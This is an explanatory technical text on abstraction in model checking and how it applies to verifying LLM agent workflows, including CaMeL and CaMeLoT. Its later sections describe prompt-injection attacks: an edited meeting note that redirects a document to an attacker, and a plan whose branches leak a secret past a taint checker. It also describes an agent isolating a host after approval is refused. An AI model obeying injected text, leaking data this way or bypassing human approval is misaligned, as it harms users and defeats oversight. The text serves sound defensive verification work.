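Clarke, Grumberg and Long used the method to verify a 16-bit multiplier, which symbolic model checking alone could not handle. Burch and colleagues had warned that multiplication would make decision diagrams unmanageable. The abstraction kept only the remainders of one factor and of the output on division by m, for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. Together, the five remainders identify any number below 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 32 = 110,880, which covers all 65,536 possible outputs. The verification took just under 30 minutes on a Sun 4.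 A multiplier that always signalled an overflow would have passed these checks, so they ruled that out with a second abstraction, which kept only the order of magnitude of each number.

### Simulation and bisimulation

A relation H between the system's states and the model's states is a simulation if two conditions hold whenever H relates a real state s to an abstract state a:

- s and a have the same labels.
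- For every real step from s to some t, the model has an arrow from a to some b such that H relates t to b.

The model simulates the system if H also relates the two initial states. Such a model is an over-approximation, meaning it allows every behaviour of the system and perhaps more. A model built with an abstraction map simulates the system as long as the map merges only states with the same labels.

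The condition on labels limits which states one can merge. Merging s3 with s5 would be wrong for the approval rule, because "asked" is true at s3 and false at s5, so neither label would fit the merged state. For a formula that doesn't mention "asked", one can safely merge s3 with s5 and s4 with s6, which leaves five states.

A simulation H is also a bisimulation if, whenever H relates s to a, every arrow from a to some b has a matching real step from s to some t that H relates to b. The five-state graph is bisimilar to the seven-state one if "isolate" and "done" are the only propositions. The seven-state graph is not bisimilar to the program with the counter, because the graph has an arrow from s1 to s5 and the program has no matching step from (s1, 1).

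Simulation allows more merging than bisimulation does. In the five-state graph, the only option in s2 is to isolate the computer, and s1 has that option too. Deleting s2 leaves a four-state graph, and each graph simulates the other. Dams, Grumberg and Gerth (1993), in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL*, showed that two models satisfy the same universal CTL formulas exactly when they simulate each other. The two graphs still differ on some other formulas. One is EF(¬isolate ∧ AX isolate), which means that the agent can reach a point where it is not yet isolating the computer but has to do so next. This formula is true in the five-state graph because of s2, and false in the four-state graph.

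### The preservation theorem

Formulas in ACTL, the A-only part of CTL described above, are also called universal. Clarke, Grumberg and Long proved that if a model over-approximates a system and their labels agree, every universal formula true in the model is also true in the system.

If x0, x1, x2, … is a path of the system, then h(x0), h(x1), h(x2), … is a path of the model, because the model has an arrow for every step of the system. The proof uses this fact in an induction on the structure of the formula. Atomic propositions and their negations have the same value at s and at h(s), because the labels agree. The cases for "and" and "or" follow directly.

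Suppose that AF f is true at h(s). Every path of the system that starts at s has a counterpart that starts at h(s), so f is true at some state h(xi) on that counterpart. By the induction hypothesis, f is true at xi. Since this holds for every path from s, AF f is true at s. The same argument covers AX, AG and "until".

The argument fails for E operators. If EF f is true at h(s), the model has a path that leads to f, but the real system may have no corresponding path. Negation before a temporal operator causes the same problem, because ¬AF f is equivalent to EG ¬f.

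### Which verdicts carry over

In an under-approximation, the system instead simulates the model, so the model has only behaviours that the system has, but may not have all of them. Once negations are moved inward so that they apply only to atomic propositions, a formula is existential if it contains only E operators and mixed if it needs both A and E.

| The model is | Universal formula | Existential formula | Mixed formula |
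|---|---|---|---|
| an over-approximation | "true" carries over, "false" proves nothing | "false" carries over, "true" proves nothing | neither verdict carries over |
| an under-approximation | "false" carries over, "true" proves nothing | "true" carries over, "false" proves nothing | neither verdict carries over |
| bisimilar to the system | both verdicts carry over | both verdicts carry over | both verdicts carry over |

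The entries for existential formulas follow from those for universal ones by negation. EF(isolate ∧ ¬asked) is the negation of AG(isolate → asked), the approval rule. If the existential formula is false in an over-approximation, the approval rule is true there and therefore also in the system, so the system cannot isolate a computer without asking. The row for under-approximations follows from the theorem with the model and the system swapped.

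AG EF done is mixed, and each of its verdicts can be wrong under either kind of approximation.

An over-approximation can give the wrong verdict on AG EF done in either direction. Suppose the approval service is sometimes offline, and an agent that sends a request to the offline service waits forever. A model that doesn't record whether the service is online has an arrow from s2 to itself, for waiting, and an arrow from s2 to s3. AG EF done is true in this model because s3 is always one step away from s2. It is false in the system, where an agent waiting for an offline service can never finish. If the model instead contains an arrow from s2 to a dead end that the real program never enters, AG EF done is false in the model and true in the system.

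An under-approximation can leave out a dead end that the agent enters, so AG EF done is true in the model but false in the system. It can also include a state but leave out the way from it to done, such as an operator cancelling the request and closing the case, so the formula is false in the model but true in the system.

Bisimulation avoids these problems but is often too strict to be useful. Clarke, Grumberg and Long found that requiring an exact match, in a sense even stricter than bisimulation, generally allowed very little simplification. To show the absence of deadlock, they recommend proving a stronger property that requires progress on every path. According to a footnote, one of the three thinks this is the right thing to prove anyway, because he prefers systems that will do something useful to systems that only might.

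In the agent workflow, AG AF done implies AG EF done, because every state has at least one path leading from it. AG AF done is also a universal property, so if it holds in an over-approximation, it holds in the system. But it is false in the seven-state graph, where the agent can gather evidence forever.

### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

The path s0, s1, s5, which refuted the approval rule on the seven-state graph, is a spurious counterexample, meaning a path that violates the rule in the model but that the real system cannot follow. The program would need a count above three to go from s1 to s5. The counterexample to AF done, in which the agent stays at s1 forever, is also spurious because the program allows at most three rounds.

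Nikolaou and colleagues accept this risk in their own models of agent plans. They write that their uncounted loops may produce false positives and block some safe plans. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) also uses "false positive" for a false alarm on an AG formula. Older papers may use the opposite term. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003) call the same kind of error a false negative.

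That 2003 paper used spurious counterexamples to improve the model. Its method, known as CEGAR, starts by checking a universal formula on a coarse abstraction. If the formula is true of the abstraction, it is also true of the system, and the process ends. If it is false, the program replays the counterexample on the real system. The process also ends if the counterexample is real. If it is spurious, it shows where the model is too coarse, so the program splits an abstract state there and checks again.

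The replay for s0, s1, s5 takes three steps:

1. The real initial state at s0 is (s0, 0).
2. The only real state at s1 that the program can reach from it in one step is (s1, 1).
3. From (s1, 1), the program has no step to s5, so the replay stops.

Clarke and colleagues call (s1, 1) a dead-end state because the replay reaches it and can't continue. They call (s1, 4) a "bad" state because its real step to s5 causes the misleading arrow. The states with counts 0, 2 and 3 are irrelevant to this counterexample. The model must now separate (s1, 1) from (s1, 4), and the irrelevant states can go on either side.

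The choice of split affects how many rounds of refinement are needed. Grumberg's *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* describes the simple option of giving the dead-end states their own abstract state. In this example, that separates count 1 from counts 0, 2, 3 and 4. The next check finds another spurious path, which goes from count 1 to the group containing count 2 and from there to s5. The approval rule passes after two more rounds, which split off count 2 and then count 3. Splitting s1 into "count at most three" and "count above three" would have taken only one round. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split that leaves the fewest abstract states is NP-hard, so their program uses a faster heuristic.

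The single split is enough for the approval rule but not for AF done, because the state "count at most three" still has an arrow to itself. Adding the whole counter to the model resolves both:

| Formula | Without the counter | With the counter |
|---|---|---|
| AG(isolate → asked) | false | true |
| EF(isolate ∧ ¬asked) | true | false |
| AF done | false | true |
| AG AF done | false | true |
| AG EF done | true | true |

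With the counter, the computation for EF(isolate ∧ ¬asked) starts at s5, adds (s1, 4) and stops because no arrow leads into (s1, 4), so s0 never enters the set. AF done now holds without the fairness constraint that the smaller model needed. AG AF done also holds, which proves AG EF done for the program.

In an example this small, the refined model is simply the program as described. Refinement is more useful when it can stop long before that point. Clarke and colleagues tried their tool on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 350 symbolic variables and 10,000 lines of code, which two existing versions of the SMV checker couldn't verify. The tool abstracted 144 of the variables, needed only three refinement steps, and led them to a subtle error in the design. Refinement always ends if the system is finite, because each round splits a state and only finitely many splits are possible, but it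 isn't guaranteed to end if the system is infinite.

The repair loop in *CaMeLoT* resembles CEGAR, as Nikolaou and colleagues point out, but it changes the plan rather than the model. It turns the counterexample into a plain-language explanation and prompts the language model to rewrite the plan. If the counterexample is spurious, the language model has to rewrite a plan that was already safe. This takes time and may exhaust the limit on repairs, but it doesn't let an unsafe plan through, because the new plan goes through the same check.

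### May and must transitions

Proving AG AF done works only for systems that always finish. Many systems have no such guarantee, and for them the original question remains, namely whether finishing stays possible. Dams, Gerth and Grumberg (1997), in *Abstract Interpretation of Reactive Systems*, use a property of this form as their example of a typical combination: on every path, in every state, some continuation reaches a reset state. Their solution is to put an over-approximation and an under-approximation into the same model, by giving it two kinds of arrow:

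- A may arrow from a to b means that some real state in a has a step to some real state in b.
- A must arrow from a to b means that every real state in a has a step to some real state in b.

Every must arrow is also a may arrow, provided that each abstract state stands for at least one real state. *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (Bruns and Godefroid, 1999) adds a third truth value, "unknown", which also applies to labels. A proposition is true at an abstract state if it is true at all the real states that the abstract state stands for, false if it is false at all of them, and unknown otherwise.

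The rules for single steps use both kinds of arrow:

| Formula | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| AX f | f is true after every may arrow | f is false after some must arrow |
| EX f | f is true after some must arrow | f is false after every may arrow |

In all other cases the value is unknown. The fixed-point equations extend these rules to "eventually", "always" and "until". To prove a formula, the program therefore computes its A operators over may arrows and its E operators over must arrows. To refute the formula, it swaps the two kinds of arrow.

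Seven of the nine arrows in the seven-state graph are must arrows. The other two start at s1. The arrow from s1 to itself exists only for counts below three, and the arrow from s1 to s5 exists only for a count above three. The arrow from s1 to s2 is a must arrow because the program allows an approval request at any count.

| Formula | Ordinary verdict on the graph | Three-valued verdict | The real program |
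|---|---|---|---|
| AG(isolate → asked) | false | unknown | true |
| AF done | false | unknown | true |
| AG EF done | true | true | true |

AG EF done is true because every state has a route to s4 or s6 along must arrows. For s1, the route goes through s2 and s3. The ordinary verdict was also correct, but this wasn't guaranteed, because verdicts on formulas that mix A and E don't generally carry over from an over-approximation to the system. The three-valued verdict does prove that the formula holds for the system. *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* (Godefroid, 2013) explains that a "true" or "false" on such a model holds for the system whatever the formula.

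The extra information takes little computation to obtain. In *Generalized Model Checking* (2000), Bruns and Godefroid reduced three-valued checking to two ordinary checks, and Godefroid reports that building the model takes about as much computation as building an ordinary abstraction.

However, this method can answer "unknown" more often than necessary. If p is unknown at a state, so is p ∨ ¬p, even though it is true whichever value p has. Bruns and Godefroid define a more thorough verdict, which is "true" if the formula is true in every complete system that fits the model. For CTL, the thorough check takes exponential time in the length of the formula in the worst case. It is often unnecessary, because Godefroid notes that the faster method is just as precise for any formula in which no proposition appears both with and without a negation. None of the three requirements above has such a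 proposition, so the two unknowns reflect information missing from the model. A program with the same may and must arrows could break the approval rule.

Splitting states can also lose information, because it can remove must arrows. Suppose that every real state in a has a step to b, and that a refinement divides b in two. If some states in a lead only to one half and others only to the other, a no longer has a must arrow to either half. Researchers have fixed this with "hyper-must" transitions, which lead to a set of abstract states instead of a single one. Godefroid reports that with these transitions, adding a predicate never loses information.

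For language-model agents, the must arrows are harder to justify. The one from s1 to s2 means that the agent can request approval in every situation s1 covers. If a language model makes the choice, the orchestrator's code shows only that the orchestrator would accept such a request. Showing that the model can produce one takes a separate argument. *Lean4Agent* (2026) explicitly assumes that if the conditions required before a language-model step hold, the step can produce a result that meets the conditions expected after it. This assumption would support a must arrow but not a claim about all paths, because the step might also produce a result that doesn't meet those conditions.

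### What a sound model of an agent has to cover

Most of the rules that people write for agents are universal, so the practical task is to build an over-approximation. *S³* (2026), which concerns finite abstractions of dynamical systems, calls an abstract model sound if it covers all real states, all initial states and all single steps. For a tool-using agent, this comes down to the following checklist:

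- **Every possible start has an initial state in the model.** An agent that resumes after a restart may begin in the middle of the workflow, with history bits already set.
- **Every step the orchestrator can take has an arrow.** This includes tool errors, timeouts, malformed replies and retries. If a timeout handler isolates the computer straight from s1 and the model has no arrow for it, the approval rule can pass on the model and fail in practice.
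- **Every choice left to a language model has an arrow for each reply that the orchestrator would act on.** According to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026), an agent that organises its work purely through free-form prompting may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition. If one node of a workflow contains such an agent, a single arrow through the node is not enough.
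- **The model covers replanning, or the checker runs again on each new plan.** Dantas and colleagues describe methods that translate an agent's plan into a Kripke structure. If the agent replaces the plan halfway, the old verdict doesn't cover the new steps. A fresh check has to start with the history bits that the run has already set.
- **Every run that stops has a final state with an arrow to itself.** This applies to crashes too, and a crashed run needs a state of its own where "done" is false.
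- **Every fairness constraint is true of the real agent.** If the agent can follow a path that a constraint excludes, the model is no longer an over-approximation.
- **Every label is exact or errs on the safe side.**

These conditions can change the verdicts. Suppose the call that isolates the computer can fail, and the orchestrator then retries it. The model now needs an arrow from s3 to itself. The approval rule remains true, since "asked" is true at s3, but AF done becomes false even with the evidence counter, because the retries might never end. AF done becomes true again only if the orchestrator limits the number of retries and the model includes that limit.

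Whether a model can safely put a label on too many states or too few depends on whether the formula negates that label. The approval rule is equivalent to AG(¬isolate ∨ asked). Here "isolate" is negated, so a model may mark too many states with it, which at worst causes a false alarm. "Asked" is not negated, so a model may mark too few states with it but never too many. If a proposition appears both with and without negation, its label has to be exact, or the model needs two labels, one for "certainly true" and one for "certainly false".

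Nikolaou and colleagues apply this principle to taint labels, which mark values that come from untrusted sources. Their rules forbid certain calls with tainted arguments, so "tainted" appears with a negation. A calendar event's description, for example, may be trustworthy if the user wrote it and untrustworthy if someone else did. Since the writer is generally unknown when the check runs, *CaMeLoT* marks every such value as tainted. Its history bit for approval records only that approval was requested, so it errs in the opposite direction if read as evidence that approval was given.

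## What a finite model of an agent leaves out

The history bit "asked" stays true even if the person on duty refuses the request and the agent isolates the computer anyway. Such a run passes through s0, s1, s2, s3 and s4 of the seven-state workflow and complies with AG(isolate → asked). The verdict is correct for the formula, so the preservation theorem hasn't failed, but neither the formula nor the labels record the person's answer.

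Finite models of agents usually also leave out the data that tools return, the reasons loops end, the probability of each choice, and any comparison between runs. An engineer can put these back, but each addition involves a tradeoff.

### The outcome of a call

We can include the answer by replacing the arrow from s2 to s3 with arrows to two new states, one for yes and one for no, and adding a bit "granted" that becomes true only on a yes. The rule is then AG(isolate → granted). It fails if the agent can reach the isolation from the "no" state.

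The plan that Nikolaou and colleagues use as their safe example could break this rule. Its last three lines request approval, isolate the host and resolve the incident. The plan doesn't store the reply, so the later steps don't depend on it. The agent isolates the host even if approval is refused, unless the approval tool itself halts the run.

Adding "if approved" to the plan would fix the agent but would not change the checker's verdict. The checker ignores branch conditions and treats every branch as a free choice, so the model would still contain a path with a refusal followed by an isolation. To exclude that path, the model would need to include both the outcome and the condition that tests it. Nikolaou and colleagues treat tools as black boxes and leave preconditions and postconditions for tool calls to future work.

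Even a recorded reply can be wrong about what happened. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish a tool's response from its effect on the world. They call a tool atomic if the response faithfully reports the effect, and list four ways in which real tools fall short:

- A request times out after the server has started or finished the work.
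- An update succeeds, but the next read still returns the old data.
- A compound action takes effect only in part, perhaps with a status code that reports success.
- Another process has changed the data since the agent last looked.

Model checking can pass an agent that breaks its rules if the model treats a tool's response as an accurate record of what happened. Suppose an agent may send a customer only one welcome message. The bit "sent" becomes true when the tool reports success, and the orchestrator retries after an error. AG(send → ¬sent) holds in this model. But if the first attempt timed out after the message had gone out, the customer gets two. A sound model has two transitions for each unclear error, one where the message went out and "sent" becomes true, and one where it didn't and "sent" stays false. The formula then fails unless the orchestrator checks whether the message went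 out before it retries.

Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that does this check. After an unclear response, it reads the external state and retries only if the action didn't happen. It also attaches an idempotency key, which lets the server recognise a repeated request. They tested it in a simulator on two tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, with 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method. At the highest fault level, where 35% of calls timed out after dispatch, the agent without the wrapper duplicated an action in 72% of the customer runs and 76% of the invoice runs. The wrapper reduced both figures to 20%.

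The comparison slightly overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the other agent was prompted to retry without checking. Most of the gain seems to come from checking. In a separate test on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for retrying without checking.

Somebody has to write a postcondition for each task, because a program can't infer from an API call what the call was supposed to achieve. Postconditions are easy to get wrong. The customer task calls for exactly one welcome message, but Mansoor and colleagues' postcondition for it tests only the customer's status and activation time. The check can also read stale data, so its result may be "unknown", and the model then needs a transition for that outcome too. Recording more outcomes also adds to the state explosion.

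### Unbounded data

The bit "asked" also doesn't record which host the request was about. In their introduction, Nikolaou and colleagues make the host an argument of the approval policy, so isolating a host requires approval for that host. The CTL rule in their experiments has no such argument, so a request about workstation 17 would satisfy the rule even if the agent then isolated workstation 18.

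With three known computers, we could add a separate bit to the model for each. If a tool can return names that nobody listed in advance, an exact model needs infinitely many states. This particular rule allows a shortcut because it concerns one computer at a time. We can pick an arbitrary computer at the start and track only the events that concern it. If the rule holds for every possible choice, it holds for all the computers.

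Other rules relate several values to one another, which raises the question of whether any finite model can be exact. Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2012) answer this question in *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* for systems that consist of a database, a finite set of actions that update it, and external services that return values. They assume nothing about how a service produces its values, and they count human operators as services. A language model also fits this description. Their requirements are formulas of a first-order μ-calculus, a logic of least and greatest fixed points that can express everything CTL can and can also refer to data.

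Without restrictions, no algorithm can decide for every agent whether even a simple proposition always holds. This follows from the halting problem. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. An agent with a growing database can store the tape in a table and carry out one step of the machine with each action. Let "halted" be true once the machine stops. An algorithm that could decide AG ¬halted for every such agent could also decide whether any Turing machine runs forever, which Turing proved impossible.

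A language model's context window has a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but it is too large for this to help in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The files, tickets and databases outside the prompt can also keep growing.

Bagheri Hariri and colleagues identify two restrictions under which an exact finite model does exist. A system is run-bounded if, for some fixed b, no run contains more than b distinct values. It is state-bounded if, for some fixed b, no state contains more than b values, though a run may go through infinitely many.

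Take an agent that follows links. It holds one web address, passes it to a tool and replaces it with the address the tool returns. The agent may see infinitely many addresses, but it never holds more than one, so the system is state-bounded. Two addresses, a and b, are enough for an exact model, with arrows from each to itself and to the other. Whenever the tool returns something new, the model can reuse the address that the agent isn't holding, because the agent has forgotten it. (This assumes that no rule names a particular address.)

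If the agent keeps a list of all the addresses it has visited, the model can no longer reuse an old address's name for a new address, because the old one is still on the list. The number of names needed therefore grows as the run goes on. Many language-model agents work like this, since the orchestrator adds every tool result to the prompt.

The two restrictions support different logics. For run-bounded systems whose services always return the same result for the same call, a formula can refer to a value even after it has disappeared from the database. For state-bounded systems whose services may return different results for the same call, a formula can follow a value only while it stays in the database. For example, "every open ticket can still be resolved, and it stays in the database until then" is allowed. If formulas can also refer to values that have disappeared, model checking becomes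 undecidable again for these systems.

Whether a system meets either restriction is undecidable. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues therefore give tests that use only the text of the actions. These run in polynomial time and never pass an unbounded system, but they reject some bounded ones. A system fails the test for state-boundedness if one cycle keeps producing new values and feeds them into another cycle that keeps storing them. The link-following agent passes, and the agent with the list fails. An engineer can restore the bound by having the orchestrator keep only the ten latest results.

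The finite model can still be very large, because the number of states is exponential in the size of the system's description. Dropping the data takes less computation but gives an over-approximation. Nikolaou and colleagues do this, keeping only the position in the plan and a set of Boolean variables.

### Loops that always end

Adding the counter to the earlier model made AF done true because the program allowed at most three rounds. If the agent instead works through a list of alerts, one per round, and the list can have any finite length, the loop still always ends, but an ordinary finite model can't show this.

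Podelski and Rybalchenko (2005), in *Transition Predicate Abstraction and Fair Termination*, explain why a finite model can run forever even when the program it represents always terminates. If a model has n states, any run with more than n steps visits some state twice, and the model can repeat the cycle between those visits forever. Their example is a loop that counts a number y down to zero. Dividing the values of y into "zero" and "positive" leaves an arrow from "positive" to itself. Dividing "positive" into finitely many smaller parts doesn't help, because the model will still contain a cycle.

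Nikolaou and colleagues list AF(done) among the properties they support but don't describe a fairness constraint. Without one, every plan that can enter a loop violates AF(done), even if the loop goes through a list of three items, because their model doesn't count iterations. Their hand-written safe plan for the security agent has no loops, so it avoids this problem.

Adding a fairness constraint would mean assuming that the agent leaves the loop. A second agent that adds two new alerts to the list for every alert it handles never finishes, but its finite model is the same as the first agent's, with a choice between another round and leaving. Under the constraint, `AF done` therefore passes for both.

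The first agent has a quantity that keeps going down, and the second doesn't. A ranking function assigns a natural number to each state in such a way that every step lowers it. Natural numbers can't go down forever, so the run must end. Pnueli (2004), in *Keys in Formal Verification*, gives a ranking function for the countdown loop. The program tests whether y is positive, subtracts 1, executes an empty instruction and returns to the test:

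| Next instruction | Rank |
|---|---|
| test whether y > 0 | 3y + 1 |
| subtract 1 from y | 3y |
| empty instruction | 3y + 2 |
| finished | 0 |

Starting from y = 2, the ranks are 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The same function works for the first agent if y is the number of alerts left, but it fails for the second because y is higher after every round.

In *Verification by Augmented Finitary Abstraction*, Kesten and Pnueli show how to use such arguments in a finite model. They add a progress monitor to the system before abstracting it. In the simplest case, the monitor records whether a ranking function went down or up at each step. The abstraction drops the rank but keeps these two labels. A fairness constraint then requires that if the rank goes down infinitely often, it also goes up infinitely often. This is true of any quantity whose values are natural numbers, so adding the constraint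 requires no assumptions about the agent.

The rank only goes down in the first agent's endless loop, so the constraint excludes that loop and AF done passes. In the second agent's endless loop, the rank goes both down and up in every round, so the loop satisfies the constraint and AF done fails, as it should.

Kesten and Pnueli proved that this method is sound and complete. Whenever a system has a property expressible in their temporal logic, there is a monitor and a finite abstraction that prove it. The theorem doesn't supply the ranking function, though, so whoever writes the proof has to find one.

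Podelski and Rybalchenko automated part of the search by abstracting pairs of states instead of single states. For the countdown, one abstract element contains all pairs in which the program is at the test both times, y is positive in the first state, and y is at least 1 lower in the second. Running the loop further produces only pairs of this kind. An automatic checker can verify that no infinite run has all its steps in this set. Their prototype ran such checks on more than 500 simple loops in a couple of milliseconds.

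Proving that some loops end requires an assumption as well as a ranking function. In another of Pnueli's examples, one process keeps increasing y until a second process sets a flag, and then counts y down. An agent that collects alerts until an analyst ends the shift, and then works through the backlog, has the same structure. Collecting another alert brings the end no closer, so no ranking function can decrease at that step. The proof has to assume that the analyst eventually ends the shift. It can use a ranking function only for the backlog.

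If a language model decides when to stop, no quantity in the prompt has to decrease. The orchestrator can provide a ranking function by giving the agent a budget of calls and subtracting one for each call. If every call also has a timeout, the run is certain to end. This proves AF done, but it doesn't prove that the agent resolved the incident, because the run may end when the budget runs out.

### How often something happens

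The model includes the transition from s1 to s5, the unapproved isolation, whether the agent takes it once in ten alerts or once in a million, so every CTL formula gives the same result for both agents.

A Markov chain replaces the free choice at each state with probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose that at s1 the agent gathers more evidence with probability 0.6, requests approval with probability 0.399 and isolates the computer directly with probability 0.001. Let x be the probability of ever reaching s5 from s1. The agent can reach s5 directly or after gathering more evidence and returning to s1, so x = 0.001 + 0.6x. This gives x = 0.0025, or one alert in 400. Over 1,000 independent alerts, the probability of at least one unapproved isolation is about 92%.

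Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces the quantifiers A and E with bounds on probability. The formula P≤0.01[F(isolate ∧ ¬asked)] means that the probability of ever reaching an unapproved isolation is at most 1%. This formula is true in this model, although AG(isolate → asked) is false. AF done is also false, because the agent could stay at s1 forever, but P≥1[F done] is true, because the probability of staying there for n more rounds is 0.6^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

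A Markov decision process combines choices with random transitions. Each state offers a choice of actions, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next states. A policy, which fixes the choice in every state, turns the process into a Markov chain.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model as a policy. The tool describes the current state in a prompt, turns the reply into an action and adds every state that action can lead to to a Markov chain. It repeats this for each new state, then passes the finished chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the exact probability that the policy reaches an unsafe state.

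One of the three test environments is a frozen lake, a grid of 16 squares with holes in the ice. The agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five small open models tested fell into the water with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning fell in with a probability of 0.18.

The fifth model, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0, but its Markov chain had only four states. The shortest route from the start to the goal covers seven squares, so this policy avoided the water without ever reaching the goal. Checking that an agent is useful would require a second formula for reaching the goal. Much stronger models now exist, so the probabilities are weak evidence of what language models can do today.

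Gross and colleagues' method depends on fixing the random seed so that the language model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. All the randomness in the results therefore comes from the environment, such as the slippery ice, and the verdict is exact for one fixed policy. The verdict doesn't apply to an agent that samples its replies afresh in each run, because that agent follows a different policy. They think access to next-token probabilities, which their software didn't provide, might make it possible to check such random policies exactly.

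The policies are also memoryless, so each choice depends only on the current state. An agent whose prompt contains the whole conversation isn't memoryless unless the conversation is part of the state, and then the number of states grows with every message. Each state also needs its own query to the language model. With one small reasoning model, the 17 states of the frozen lake took more than four hours, and a stock-trading environment reached the five-hour limit.

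When exact probabilities can't be obtained, an upper bound may be enough. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a monitor that uses the agent's history of actions and data accesses to compute a conservative upper bound on the probability of an unsafe state. Its rules for how sensitive data spreads can be deterministic, as when the agent copies a file, or probabilistic, as when an unreliable filter is supposed to remove the sensitive parts. A bound can also be computed without knowing how errors are related. If each of five filters misses something at most 1% of the time, the probability that at least one does is at most 5%.

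All these numbers need a source, and any errors in them carry over to the result. If the probability of going straight to isolation is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the risk per alert is about ten times as high. An attacker who can rewrite an email until the agent takes the rare branch also isn't limited by that branch's average frequency. For that case, the plain nondeterministic model is the right one because it includes every possible choice, however unlikely.

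### Information flow between runs

Some requirements aren't about what happens in any single run. Consider this plan, in the style of the ones that Nikolaou and colleagues check:

```
merger = query_ai_assistant(f"Does this email mention a merger? {email}", bool)
if merger:
    send_direct_message("Bob", "See you at three")
else:
    send_direct_message("Bob", "See you at four")
```

If Bob knows the plan, he can tell from the time whether the email mentions a merger. Whoever wrote the email can also decide which message Bob gets. If the plan sent the value of "merger" directly, the checker would label the message as tainted, because the value comes from a language model that reads untrusted text. But the recipient and both texts are constants in the plan, and the checker labels constants as trusted. It also drops the branch condition. The plan therefore passes a rule that forbids tainted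 arguments, although Bob learns the same thing as he would from the value itself.

Each yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so a plan with eight such branches can send a byte. The same gap matters for actions. If a branch isolates workstation 17, whoever wrote an email may be able to decide whether the company cuts off that computer, even though every argument of the call still counts as trusted. Plans that pass the checker also go through CaMeL's own checks when they run, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to those checks to determine who may read a value.

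The plan violates a requirement called noninterference. In its simplest form, it means that if two runs differ only in the secret, Bob sees the same messages in both. No LTL formula can express this. Let r1 be the run with a merger and the message "three", and r2 the run without a merger and the message "four". A system whose only run is r1 leaks nothing, since Bob always gets the same message, and the same is true of a system whose only run is r2. If an LTL formula expressed noninterference, r1 and r2 would therefore both satisfy it, and so would a system with both runs, even though that system leaks the secret.

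Clarkson and Schneider use the term "hyperproperties" for requirements on whole sets of runs. A CTL formula can require several paths to exist, but it can't compare two of them step by step, because it can't refer back to the first path once it moves on to the second.

One remedy is to extend the taint labels to branches, so that every call inside a branch with a tainted condition counts as tainted, whatever its arguments. This catches the messages to Bob. It also causes many false alarms, because an agent that reads an alert and decides whether to isolate a computer always branches on material that an attacker may have influenced. In practice, somebody has to list the exceptions, such as branches that a person has approved.

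The other remedy is to model two runs at once. The checker puts two copies of the system side by side, gives them the same ordinary inputs but different secrets, and checks that their visible messages always agree. In the combined model this is an ordinary safety property, which CTL can express with AG. However, combining the copies squares the number of states.

A language model may by chance return different replies to the two copies even when their prompts are identical, and the checker would then report a leak that doesn't exist. To avoid this, the copies must share a reply whenever their prompts match. The finite model must then record enough about the prompts to determine whether they match, which brings back the problem of unbounded data.

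### Claims about the order of calls

A claim such as "the agent never makes the isolation call before the approval request" needs none of these additions. It concerns only the calls, which the orchestrator makes and can record exactly, whatever the tools reply. Leaving out the data and the loop counts only adds paths, so if the claim holds in the model, it also holds in the workflow. A single run is enough to violate the claim, so checking it doesn't require comparing runs. If no path violates it, there is no probability to estimate.

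The same is true of claims such as AG ¬delete_backup, which means that the agent can never call delete_backup. Both kinds of claim still depend on the model having a transition for every step the orchestrator can take.

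## Experiments that check an agent's plan before it runs

Many agents choose each tool call only after seeing the result of the previous one, which leaves a model checker little to examine in advance. In CaMeL, a language model instead writes the whole plan as a short program before it reads any outside data, so a checker can work out the possible orders of calls from the program text. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which translates such a plan into a transition system and checks CTL formulas on it before the first tool runs.

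### CaMeL's two models and its check on every call

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces prompt injection to language models receiving the user's instructions and the material they read as one stream of text. As a remedy, Willison, a software developer, had proposed in 2023 dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted material. The privileged model never receives that material or the quarantined model's output, and refers to results only by name, as in "Display $email-summary-1 to the user".

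This protects the steps of the plan but not the data that passes through them. Google DeepMind's researchers illustrated the flaw with a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan, but can replace Bob's address with their own. The agent then carries out the planned steps and sends the document to the attacker.

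CaMeL keeps the two models and also tracks where each value came from and who may read it. The interpreter that runs the privileged model's Python plan records this in tags, called capabilities, attached to every value. Before each tool call, it runs that tool's policy, a Python function that returns "allowed" or "denied". The policy for `update_password`, for example, denies the call unless the new password comes from a trusted source. The system can also ask the user to approve an email before it goes to an unknown address.

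Researchers often test such defences on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. One task is to pay the bill in a certain text file. The benchmark also has 629 security test cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker goal in the same setting, such as sending money to the attacker's account. An ordinary program decides whether the agent completed a task by inspecting its answer and comparing the simulated inboxes, accounts and files before and after the run.

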